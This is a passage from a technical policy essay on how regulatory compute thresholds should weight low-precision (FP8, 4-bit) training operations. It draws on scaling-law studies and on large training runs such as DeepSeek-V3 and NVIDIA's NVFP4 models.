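The discount also doesn't seem to track capability. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the later type with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. It reports that the model performs on par with leading open-weight, full-precision models of similar size. The models weren't matched by training compute, so this doesn't show that each operation was worth the same. But it would be surprising if the model had gained only as much from its training as a 16-bit model would from a thirty-eighth of the operations.

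The discount also conflicts with the equal-counting rule in Erben and colleagues' own annex. That rule would count an FP8 operation in full, while the 0.16ND formula would count a BitNet operation as one thirty-eighth of an operation. In the BitNet passage, they also recommend calculating the "actual operations performed", which is compatible with equal counting and would give roughly 4ND to 6ND, depending on the chip. The 0.16ND formula conflicts with both recommendations, and regulators should not use it to decide whether a model is above a threshold.

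### Loss

Bit length, speed and energy all measure what an operation costs. A loss-based weight measures how much it improves the model.

To find a weight for 4-bit operations, researchers would train several 16-bit models with different amounts of compute and plot loss against compute. They would then train a model with 4-bit operations and find the point on the 16-bit curve with the same loss. If 10²² operations at 4 bits achieved the same loss as 8 × 10²¹ at 16 bits, the weight would be 0.8.

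Kumar and colleagues' scaling law offers a shortcut because it treats low precision as a reduction in the number of useful parameters. Suppose the law implied that 80% of a model's N parameters remained useful at some precision. A 16-bit model with 0.8N parameters, trained on the same D tokens, should then reach the same loss with 6 × 0.8N × D operations, which again gives a weight of 0.8. Strictly, 0.8 would be an upper limit, because the 16-bit developer might reach that loss with fewer operations by choosing a better balance of parameters and data.

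If regulators want a threshold to track capability, this is the most defensible basis for a discount. But it is much harder to write into law than bit length, because the weight depends on the whole training method, not just the number format. Kumar and colleagues kept the model's architecture fixed and caution that architectural changes can close much of the gap with full precision. Better methods would therefore raise the 4-bit weight towards 1, and an outdated table of weights would give developers too large a discount.

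A discount could also need to count the same format differently within one run. Kumar and colleagues found that a model's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and its attention calculations differ in their sensitivity to low precision. They reduced precision only in the forward pass. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the backward pass is especially sensitive to rounding errors that tend in one direction, so a 4-bit operation there might contribute more or less to the model than one in the forward pass.

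### The "standard FLOP"

David A. Dalrymple (2023), in *Compute Thresholds*, proposed a set of weights that fits this approach. Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, posted the proposal on the online forum LessWrong by July 2023, about three months before the US executive order. It would require inspectors to oversee training runs above one threshold and forbid runs above a higher one by default. Both thresholds would use "standard FLOPs", in which each multiplication has a weight:

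| Format | Standard FLOPs per multiplication | Relative to FP16 | Bit-length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| FP8 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| FP16 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| FP32 | 1.3 | 1.08 | 2 |
| FP64 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 4 |

NF4 is a 4-bit format whose 16 values are closest together near zero, where most of a network's parameters lie. FP64 uses 16 times as many bits as NF4, but its weight in the discount is less than twice as large. Each doubling of precision adds less weight than the one before, and going from FP32 to FP64 adds only 0.03. One would expect this if the first extra bits helped a model learn and later ones were mostly redundant.

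These numbers are guesses that Dalrymple offered as negotiable examples, without citing any experiments. Dalrymple proposed basing the final weights on evidence, such as training runs that differ only in number format, compared by perplexity (a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with loss).

The proposal uses FP8 as its reference format, so a threshold of 10²⁶ standard FLOPs would be slightly stricter for 16-bit training than the executive order's threshold. An FP16 run would reach it after about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The proposal gives weights only for multiplications, although half of the operations in the 6ND formula are additions.

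US export controls provide a precedent for weighting operations by their usefulness. For more than a decade, they measured computer performance in a way that counted operations on short numbers. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, explained that this could overstate a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The replacement formula counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, so operations on shorter numbers have a weight of zero. It then multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The bureau based the 0.3 roughly on how the two types of processor performed in a range of applications.

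These weights suited the scientific computing that the Bureau wanted to control in 2006. Today, the same formula would give an AI training run in BF16, FP8 or FP4 a total of zero. Weights based on usefulness need a clear statement of what the operations are useful for, and need updating when those uses change.

### One run under every weight

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations in which the whole forward pass uses 4-bit inputs and the whole backward pass uses 8-bit inputs. This is a simplified version of Thinking Machines Lab's recipe. One third of the operations are 4-bit and two thirds are 8-bit, so the bit-length total is

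(1/3 × 0.25 + 2/3 × 0.5) × 10²⁶ ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁵

The other weights work the same way. The table gives each total as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, assuming for the "standard FLOP" that the NF4 weight applies to any 4-bit format.

| Method | 4-bit weight | 8-bit weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 1 | 10²⁶ |
| "Standard FLOP" | 0.58 | 0.83 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Bit length | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
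| GB300 throughput | 0.17 | 0.5 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Energy (product of bit widths) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

The highest total is more than five times the lowest. The totals for bit length and GB300 throughput are close only because the 8-bit backward pass makes up at least 80% of each. If the whole run used 4-bit inputs, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ weighted by bit length, 1.7 × 10²⁵ by GB300 throughput, and 6 × 10²⁴ by energy. The energy-weighted total would be a sixteenth of the total if all operations counted equally.

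Smaller choices also change the result. If 16% of the operations stayed in BF16 to keep training stable, and the rest kept the same mix of 4 and 8 bits, the bit-length total would rise from 4.2 × 10²⁵ to 5.1 × 10²⁵. If every addition took the FP32 weight of 1.3, because the running totals have 32 bits, the "standard FLOP" total would rise from 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 8.8 × 10²⁵.

Under the "standard FLOP" weights, a developer who kept the original mix of formats could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching a threshold equivalent to 10²⁶ 16-bit operations. The limit would be 2.4 × 10²⁶ with bit-length weights and 5.3 × 10²⁶ with energy weights.

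## How much does a low-precision operation improve a model?

To measure how much a low-precision operation contributes to a model, researchers train many small models at different precisions and fit a formula to their losses. In the best fits from 2025, an 8-bit operation is worth about as much as a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation is worth about 0.6 to 0.7 times as much. These ratios depend on the training recipe and the amount of data, and the models used to estimate them were trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's compute threshold.

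### Adding precision to a scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The standard form, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022 with their Chinchilla model, is

L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in 6ND. The other letters are positive constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data.

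Kumar and colleagues added precision by replacing N with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a and P_kv are the numbers of bits used for the weights, the activations and the stored values that attention looks up. Each bracket is close to 1 at high bit counts and falls as bits are removed. The γ constants set how early the fall begins. N_eff/N is the effective-parameter multiplier, written ε below.

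To fit the formula, they trained 465 language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They varied the precision of each part from 3 to 12 bits and trained BF16 models for comparison. They simulated low precision on ordinary chips by rounding the numbers in the forward pass to few-bit integer values. They then checked the formula's predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

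The fitted γ values are 2.67 for weights, 2.21 for activations and 0.96 for attention. The fit also adds a constant to each exponent (0.30, 1.41 and 2.42), which the published formula leaves out for readability. These constants make a large difference at low precision. With them included, the multiplier is:

- at 8 bits: 0.93 × 0.89 × 1.00 ≈ 0.83
- at 4 bits: 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.83 ≈ 0.19

Activations account for most of the loss at 4 bits. That may partly reflect the experiment, because each grid of activations shared one scale factor, while the weights had one for each channel. At 3 bits the activation bracket is negative, so the formula makes no sense. Training runs with 3-bit activations often failed, so the researchers left them out of the fit.

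They also warn that their constants are unlikely to carry over to other architectures and datasets, and present the shape of the formula as their main finding. But a formula with a different shape performed about as well. On runs held back from the fit, the formula for weight precision explained 82% of the variation in loss, while a version that also discounted the data explained 84% with one more constant.

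### Why the loss-based weight equals ε

Suppose low precision turns N parameters into εN useful ones, and ε is the same for every model size and amount of data. A developer with C operations chooses N and D to minimise

A·(εN)^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E, where 6ND = C

The low-precision model has M = εN useful parameters. Its loss is A·M^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E, the ordinary law for a high-precision model with M parameters. Since N = M/ε, the budget becomes 6MD = εC. A high-precision developer with εC operations minimizes the same loss under the same budget, so both developers reach the same lowest loss. Each low-precision operation is therefore worth ε high-precision ones.

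For example, if a developer uses 10²⁶ low-precision operations and ε is 0.64, the best achievable loss is that of a 16-bit run with 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If α and β are equal, as Kumar and colleagues assumed in their fit, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow with the square root of compute. The smaller 16-bit run would then have 0.8 times as many parameters and tokens as the best 16-bit run at 10²⁶. To get that many useful parameters, the low-precision developer needs 0.8 ÷ 0.64 = 1.25 times as many actual parameters as the best 16-bit run at 10²⁶. So the low-precision developer should train a larger model on less data than a 16-bit developer with the same number of operations.

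Some scaling-law fits discount the data as well as the parameters. In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) argue that rounding in the forward pass mainly reduces the number of useful parameters, while rounding in the backward pass makes each token less useful. They replace the parameter count N with ε_N × N and the token count D with ε_D × D. Substituting these into the compute budget C gives ε_N × ε_D × C, so the weight for a low-precision operation is the product of the two multipliers.

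### The optimum at 7 to 8 bits

Kumar and colleagues searched for the most efficient way to train a model and found that the best precision was about 7 to 8 bits. They assumed that the resources an operation requires are proportional to its bit width, so the result is not evidence for weighting operations by bit length.

The derivation above shows how much that assumption matters. If a P-bit operation uses P/16 as much of a fixed budget as a 16-bit operation, the budget allows 16/P times as many operations, each worth ε. The best precision is therefore the one with the highest ε/P. With the fitted constants, this ratio is 0.062 at 16 bits, 0.103 at 8 bits, 0.106 at 7 bits and 0.048 at 4 bits.

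If the resources used by an operation instead scaled with the square of its bit width, as in the idealised energy weight, the same constants would put the optimum at 5 to 6 bits. If every operation used the same resources, more bits would always be better. A regulator who wants to track capability needs only ε. At 8 bits, this fit puts ε at 0.83, compared with a bit-length weight of 0.5.

### Fitted weights from 8 bits down to 1

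A few months later, a better rounding method changed the 4-bit figure. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter. It too used low-bit integers for weights and activations in the forward pass and kept the backward pass at 16 bits.

Their method first applies a Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in a group so that no outlier dominates. It then picks the scale that minimises the average rounding error for bell-shaped data. In the backward pass, it leaves out the gradient for any number that the rounding moved too far. The fitted multiplier was 0.70 at 4 bits, compared with 0.19 from Kumar and colleagues' constants. At 8 bits it was 1.02, which probably reflects noise in the fit rather than a real advantage over 16 bits.

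Quartet runs all three matrix multiplications of each linear layer in MXFP4, including the two in the backward pass. For models with 30 million parameters, Castro and colleagues fitted an ε_N of 0.64 and an ε_D of 0.94, which multiply to a weight of about 0.60. They treat 8-bit training as lossless and use it as the baseline for comparing methods.

| Estimate | Low-precision part | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
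|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-length weight | any | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Kumar and colleagues | forward pass, integer | 0.83 | 0.19 | none | none |
| QuEST, Panferov and colleagues | forward pass, integer | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Quartet, Castro and colleagues | both passes, MXFP4 | baseline | 0.60 | none | none |

Weighting operations by bit length undervalues 8-bit operations in both fits that cover them. It undervalues 4-bit operations by a factor of more than two if the developer uses a good recipe. It is roughly right at 2 bits and overvalues 1-bit operations. Dalrymple's "standard FLOP" weights were guesses, but they agree well with the fits. Relative to FP16, they are 0.58 for a 4-bit multiplication and 0.83 for an 8-bit one.

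The 1-bit figure of 0.02 is close to the one thirty-eighth implied by the 0.16ND formula for BitNet. The match doesn't support that formula, because QuEST's 1-bit models also had 1-bit activations, while BitNet keeps its activations at 8 bits. When Panferov and colleagues reduced the precision of only the weights, 1-bit models were surprisingly competitive with 3-bit models of the same size in memory.

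A weight of 0.60 reflects a small difference in loss. Castro and colleagues' model with 30 million parameters reached a loss of 3.30 after 3 billion tokens, and their fitted law predicts about 3.21 for a high-precision model of the same size on the same data. Loss falls so slowly with compute that this 3% gap corresponds to a large difference in operations.

These multipliers also apply to a whole training run, and they are hard to convert into a weight for each format. In QuEST's 4-bit runs, only the forward pass, a third of the operations, used 4 bits. If the 16-bit operations in the backward pass count in full, the 4-bit operations need a weight of 0.10 for the total to match the run's multiplier of 0.70. At 3 bits, where the multiplier is 0.43, the weight would have to be −0.71.

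A negative weight makes no sense in a law. It arises because a low-precision forward pass makes the model less capable, which makes the 16-bit backward pass that corrects it less useful. A regulator who wanted a loss-based discount would have to multiply the run's total by a single ε for the whole recipe, which the formula C_w = Σ w(b) × n(b) can't do.

### What happens with much more data

The weight equals ε only if the developer can choose the best balance of parameters and data. Many developers instead train a small model on far more data, because a small model is cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues cite Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 for the Chinchilla balance.

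Castro and colleagues' fitted constants show how the weight of a 4-bit operation depends on the amount of training data. Suppose two developers must each produce a model with 200 million parameters, one in MXFP4 and one at high precision. If the 4-bit developer trains on 25 tokens per parameter, the other developer can match the loss with 67% of the operations. If the 4-bit developer trains on 800 tokens per parameter, the other needs only 20%, because the 4-bit model's loss is then limited mainly by its number of useful parameters, and more data does little to make up for that.

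If the high-precision developer must keep the same number of tokens per parameter but can choose a smaller model, the weight of a 4-bit operation falls from 0.62 to 0.46. A 4-bit developer might also choose a larger parameter count, because 4-bit parameters take up less memory. In *QuEST*, 4-bit models had a lower loss than BF16 models almost four times their size in memory.

Another possibility is that ε itself falls as the data grows. Researchers at Tencent and three universities trained 366 models for *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), with 41 to 679 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens. They added a penalty for low precision to the standard law:

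penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log₂(block size) ÷ [γ × (exponent bits + 0.5)^δ × (mantissa bits + 0.5)^ν]

The penalty grows with the data and shrinks with the size of the model. The researchers' interpretation is that more training packs more knowledge into each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it. Rearranging their law gives the multiplier on parameters at a given amount of data, here for blocks of 128 numbers:

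| Training tokens | FP8 (E4M3) | FP4 (E2M1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 trillion | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 10 trillion | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Under this law, a fixed weight of 1 would be nearly right for FP8 over the whole range, but no fixed weight would work for FP4. Using blocks of 16 raises the FP4 multiplier at 100 billion tokens from 0.75 to 0.85, even though the format of each number stays the same.

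The scaling law also implies that adding data eventually makes a model worse. As D grows, the law's second term falls but the penalty rises, and past a critical amount of data the penalty rises faster than that term falls. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the researchers put this point at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. Past 0.4 trillion tokens, additional FP4 operations would make the model worse, so their weight would be negative.

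There are reasons to doubt the FP4 figure. The fitted runs stopped at 100 billion tokens, so all three critical points are extrapolations, although the researchers checked the law on a few models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used plain rounding to the nearest value, which can introduce a consistent error into the gradients and so may overstate the penalty. On the other hand, they rounded only one of the two inputs to each matrix multiplication, while a real 4-bit multiplication needs both at 4 bits, so the true penalty could be larger. For a model with 12 billion parameters and blocks of 16, as in NVFP4, their formula gives a critical point of about 1.2 trillion tokens, which production-scale runs can test.

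The value of a low-precision training operation also depends on the precision at which the developer runs the finished model. Castro and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters by perplexity, where lower is better. The BF16 model scored 16.40. Rounding it to MXFP4 after training raised this to 18.19, while a model trained in MXFP4 from the start scored 17.77. For a developer who plans to run the model at 4 bits, the 4-bit training operations were therefore worth more than the BF16 ones. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding after training does more damage the longer a model has trained, and that extra training data can even make the rounded model worse. I expect a regulator to care most about the strongest version a developer could run, which here is the BF16 model.

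### The same format with different rounding

A number format determines which values a chip can store, but the developer chooses how to round to them. Castro and colleagues compared several rounding methods in MXFP4, testing the forward and backward passes separately. For the backward pass, they estimated the data multiplier when training on 800 tokens per parameter.

| Rounding method | Forward pass (ε_N) | Backward pass (ε_D) |
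|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| To the nearest value | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| QuEST's method | 0.65 | 0.18 |

In the forward pass, the size of each error matters most, and QuEST's method keeps errors small. In the backward pass, it matters more that errors average out to zero, which favours stochastic rounding even though its individual errors are larger.

If the effects of the two passes multiply, the best combination in the table has a weight of 0.65 × 0.85 ≈ 0.55 and the worst 0.44 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08, even though both use the same format and number of operations. In shorter runs, below about 400 tokens per parameter, rounding to the nearest value worked better in the backward pass because its errors, which lean one way, had less time to build up.

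Whole training recipes differ even more. Castro and colleagues retrained their small models with earlier 4-bit methods, using the same data and settings. The strongest of these methods, LUQ-INT4, had multipliers of 0.50 and 0.15, for a weight of about 0.08. The floating-point version of the same method had a weight of about 0.001, and two other methods were unstable. Castro and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method and had adapted some of them from 8-bit training, so the original developers might have got better results. Even so, we can tell very little about what an operation is worth from knowing only that it is 4-bit.

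Recipes have continued to improve. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the noise of stochastic rounding in NVFP4. Its method randomly rotates the numbers, rounds each one to the nearest value, and then corrects the scale factor of each block. Only the 8-bit scale factors need stochastic rounding. On bell-shaped test data, the mean squared error fell from 0.0235 with stochastic rounding to 0.0094, close to the 0.0090 of rounding to the nearest value alone. The errors still averaged out.

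In models with up to 1.9 billion parameters and 38 billion training tokens, the new recipe closed 15% to 25% of the gap in loss between earlier NVFP4 recipes and BF16. The paper gives no multipliers, but by a rough conversion, closing a fifth of the gap would raise a recipe with a weight of 0.60 to about 0.66. After further training, benchmark scores didn't differ significantly between 4-bit recipes. The researchers suggest that the further training was too short and the tests too small to reveal the improvement.

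### Does the weight shrink as runs grow?

All these fits assume that the law keeps its form at larger scales. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (Wang and Mahoney, October 2026) proves results for a much simpler system in which that assumption can fail. The system is a two-layer linear network with a fixed random first layer, and training adjusts only the second. At every step, stochastic rounding changes the numbers used in the forward pass, the backward pass or both.

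For a model that averages its parameters over the whole run, the lowest achievable error falls as a power of compute, F. The power depends on which pass uses rounding and on two constants, a and b, that describe the data. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the values in their simulations, the results are:

| Rounding | Lowest error falls as | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | F^(−1/6) | 1 |
| Forward pass only | F^(−1/6) | constant |
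| Backward pass only | F^(−1/7) | falls as F^(−1/7) |
| Both passes | F^(−1/8) | falls as F^(−1/4) |

The weight in the last column is the number of exact operations needed to reach a given error, divided by the number of low-precision operations needed to reach the same error. With rounding in both passes, F operations reach an error proportional to F^(−1/8). Exact arithmetic reaches that error with about F^(3/4) operations, so the weight is about F^(−1/4) and falls tenfold each time compute grows 10,000-fold. The EU threshold is about 26,000 times the compute of the largest QuEST run, which used about 4 × 10²⁰ operations.

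That rate shouldn't be applied to language models. The theorem covers fixed features, fresh data at every step and a particular kind of averaging. In Wang and Mahoney's simulations, which didn't meet all of the theorem's conditions, error fell faster with compute than the theorem predicts for rounding in both passes. Wang and Mahoney also show that a developer can nearly restore the original rate by adding bits as the model grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its width. Still, the result shows that a weight measured on small models could be too high for large ones, even if the recipe stays the same, and that this is most likely with 4-bit backward passes.

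### Why a table of weights would go out of date

Better training recipes raise the weight. The 4-bit multiplier was 0.19 in the law Kumar and colleagues published in November 2024 and 0.70 in QuEST, published in February 2025, although both used low-bit integers in the forward pass. Some of that difference comes from the architecture, the data and the way each team fitted its law. The comparison between LUQ-INT4 and Quartet is cleaner because the data and settings were the same. The weight was 0.08 for LUQ-INT4 and 0.60 for Quartet.

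Suppose lawmakers had used the best evidence available at the end of 2024 to count each 4-bit operation as 0.19 of a 16-bit operation. A developer could have done about 5.3 × 10²⁶ 4-bit operations before reaching a threshold of 10²⁶. If a better training recipe made each one as useful as 0.60 of a 16-bit operation, the model would match one trained with about 3.2 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations, more than three times the threshold. To prevent this, a regulator would have to repeat the experiments whenever recipes improved, and developers might not publish their best recipes.

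## What have large training runs at 8 and 4 bits shown?

Developers have published training runs thousands of times larger than those used to fit the scaling laws, and low precision did little apparent harm in them. Loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 baseline for models trained mostly in FP8, and within about 1.5% of a higher-precision baseline for models trained mostly in NVFP4. If loss falls with compute at a commonly assumed rate, the 4-bit results imply a weight of about 0.74 to 0.92 for the whole run. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate, and only one of the 4-bit comparisons had a baseline that ran to full length.

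### DeepSeek-V3 and the move to 8 bits

In December 2024, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND formula. According to the company's follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), it was the first large open-source model to use FP8 for training.

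Most of the matrix multiplications ran in FP8, in both the forward and backward passes. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the parts that stayed at higher precision: the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, the attention calculations, the normalisation layers and the gating that picks experts for each token.

The additions also needed more precision, because NVIDIA's chips of that generation kept only about 14 bits of the running total when they multiplied FP8 numbers. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit registers after every 128 products. It also gave each small group of numbers its own scale factor, much as block-scaled formats do.

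DeepSeek tested its FP8 recipe on two smaller models before training V3, but didn't train a second V3 in BF16 for comparison. It trained the smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly 1.3 trillion and 0.9 trillion tokens respectively. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the loss differed by less than 0.25% between FP8 and BF16 in both cases. That agrees with the small-scale fits, in which an 8-bit operation was worth about as much as a 16-bit one.

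Other FP8 training methods might not do as well. A later revision of *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write custom software if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money. It calls for rigorous tests of whether each new method matches BF16, since a method might work only with the architectures and settings its developers tuned it on.

### A 4-bit run with a full-length baseline

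NVIDIA's researchers ran the cleanest large test of 4-bit training in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice, each time on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in NVFP4 and once in FP8. Each run took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about 1,800 times as many as the largest QuEST run.

The researchers held the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, constant for the first 80% of training and then gradually lowered it. During the constant phase, the NVFP4 loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 loss. As the learning rate fell, the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5%. Switching to BF16 for this last phase narrowed the gap. A developer could therefore do most of a run in 4 bits and recover some of the lost accuracy at the end.

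This result counts against the most pessimistic of the small-scale predictions. The scaling law from Tencent and its university partners implied that training a model of this size in FP4 on more than about 1.2 trillion tokens would start to harm it. NVIDIA trained its model on more than eight times as many tokens, and the loss tracked the FP8 loss throughout. But the recipes differed. Tencent's researchers rounded to the nearest value, while NVIDIA used stochastic rounding for gradients, spread out the outliers in part of the backward pass and kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16.

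NVIDIA also tested which parts of its recipe mattered. Starting from a copy of the model at 3.43 trillion tokens, it removed stochastic rounding, the spreading of outliers and the two-dimensional scaling of weights, one at a time. Each removal increased the loss.

NVIDIA used two-dimensional scaling, which gives each square block of 16 × 16 weights one scale factor, so that a weight rounds to the same value in the forward and backward passes. The forward pass reads the grid of weights along its rows, while the backward pass reads it along its columns. If each block were a strip of 16 numbers, a weight would share its scale factor with different neighbours in each pass and might round to two different values. The backward pass would then calculate gradients for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

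Some of these techniques had no measurable effect on smaller models or shorter runs. This is a reason to be cautious about small-scale fits, because an experiment with a 100-million-parameter model can miss a problem that appears only in larger models or longer runs.

The researchers also compared the two finished models on standard benchmarks, running both in BF16. These are some of the scores:

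| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 67.01 | 70.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

The MMLU-Pro scores are almost identical, but some of the others differ by about three points in either direction. The researchers suspect that noise explains the lower coding scores. Noise could also explain the gains on AGIEval and GSM8K, since cruder arithmetic is unlikely to have made the model better at mathematics. Benchmarks this noisy can rule out a collapse in capability, but they aren't precise enough for a regulator to decide whether a 4-bit operation should have a weight of 0.75 or 1.

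### Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) described a production mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times as many as in the earlier study.

All three matrix multiplications in an NVFP4 layer used 4-bit inputs, including the two in the backward pass. But NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers at higher precision, along with the attention projections, several other kinds of projection, the embedding layers and the extra layers that predict more than one token ahead.

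A full BF16 baseline would have doubled the size of the project, so NVIDIA compared the NVFP4 run with short BF16 branches. At 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, the researchers copied the model, switched everything to BF16 and trained the copy for another 74 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the full run. The training losses of the branch and the NVFP4 run over the same stretch differed by less than 0.4% on average.

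| Branch starts at | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The last figure in the table isn't good evidence that the two versions agree closely, even though it shows almost no difference between their losses. Training had become unstable at about 16 trillion tokens, and the relative difference shrank towards zero as both losses rose.

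The other two branches could understate how much 4-bit training hurts the model. Both gaps were still growing when the branches ended. Both branches also came before NVIDIA began to lower the learning rate at 15 trillion tokens, and in the 12-billion-parameter study that phase widened the gap from under 1% to over 1.5%. Each branch also started from a model that had been trained in NVFP4 until then, and 74 billion tokens of BF16 training may not have been enough to catch up with a model trained in BF16 from the start.

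The gap may overstate how much capability was lost. Much of it opened within the first few billion tokens, and part of that is probably the direct effect of rounding in the forward pass. This part disappears when the model is run in BF16, so a regulator interested in the strongest usable version of the model shouldn't count it as lost capability.

The run also became unstable twice, and 4-bit multiplication doesn't seem to have caused the first failure. To speed up communication between chips, NVIDIA had started summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. The layers that predict further ahead contributed very small gradients to these sums, which were lost to rounding in BF16. Training became unstable at about 8 trillion tokens and recovered after the researchers returned to an earlier copy of the model and to FP32 sums. Weighting each multiplication by the precision of its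 inputs would not account for this kind of error.

NVIDIA never found the cause of the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 didn't prevent it, but lowering the learning rate from 15 trillion tokens onwards did, and the company settled on a total of 20 trillion. This doesn't fully rule out NVFP4 as the cause, because the numbers passing through the early layers had started to grow abnormally at about 7.5 trillion tokens, and a switch at 16 trillion could have come too late to repair the damage. Only a run in BF16 from the beginning could show whether NVFP4 was responsible.

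The finished base model scored 79.1 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 69.2 for the best of the four other open models in NVIDIA's comparison. So a mostly 4-bit run can produce a strong model. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of precision, because the models also differ in architecture and data, and NVIDIA trained its own on synthetic questions that it generated from the training sets of many public benchmarks.

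### From a loss gap to a weight

To convert these gaps into compute, suppose loss is proportional to C^(−k), where C is training compute and k is a small constant. If a low-precision run ends with a loss that is higher by a fraction g, a high-precision run could have reached the same loss with a fraction w of the operations, where

w^(−k) = 1 + g, so w = (1 + g)^(−1/k)

For small gaps, w is close to 1 − g/k. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found an exponent k of about 0.05 for runs that make the best use of their compute. With that exponent, a gap of 0.4% gives w = 1.004^(−20) ≈ 0.92. By this estimate, low precision reduced Nemotron 3 Ultra's effective compute by about 8%.

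The exponent matters as much as the gap:

| Comparison | Loss gap | w if k = 0.10 | w if k = 0.05 | w if k = 0.03 | w if k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test models, FP8 against BF16 | 0.25% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVFP4 against BF16 branches | 0.4% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 12-billion-parameter model, NVFP4 against FP8 | 1.5% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

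The first two gaps are upper limits that the developers reported, so those weights are lower limits for the comparisons they made.

An exponent of 0.05 may be too high for large runs. A pure power law assumes that loss can fall to zero, while the Chinchilla law has a floor, E. In DeepMind's published fit, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^(−0.15) when the developer balances parameters and data. For the Chinchilla model, that part was about 13% of the total. A 1% increase in compute would therefore have reduced the total loss by about 0.13 × 0.15%, or 0.02%, so k was about 0.02. As a model gets closer to the floor, k shrinks and a given percentage gap in loss represents more compute.

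These constants don't apply directly to Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its training loss was near 1.13, well below the floor of 1.69 in DeepMind's fit, because it used different data and divided text into tokens differently. NVIDIA could measure the right exponent by training a few smaller BF16 models on the same data. Until someone does, a range of about 0.8 to 0.95 seems better justified for this run than a single figure of 0.92, and the true gap could be larger than the one measured in the branches.

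The multipliers from Quartet's small-scale fits gave a 4-bit weight of 0.60, also against an 8-bit baseline. The 12-billion-parameter run gives 0.74 if k is 0.05 but 0.61 if k is 0.03, so it is compatible with that result. Nemotron 3 Ultra looks clearly better than the small-scale result, and NVIDIA notes that its gap was smaller than those of the company's smaller models. This is encouraging for 4-bit training at scale, although some of the improvement may come from differences in how the gap was measured.

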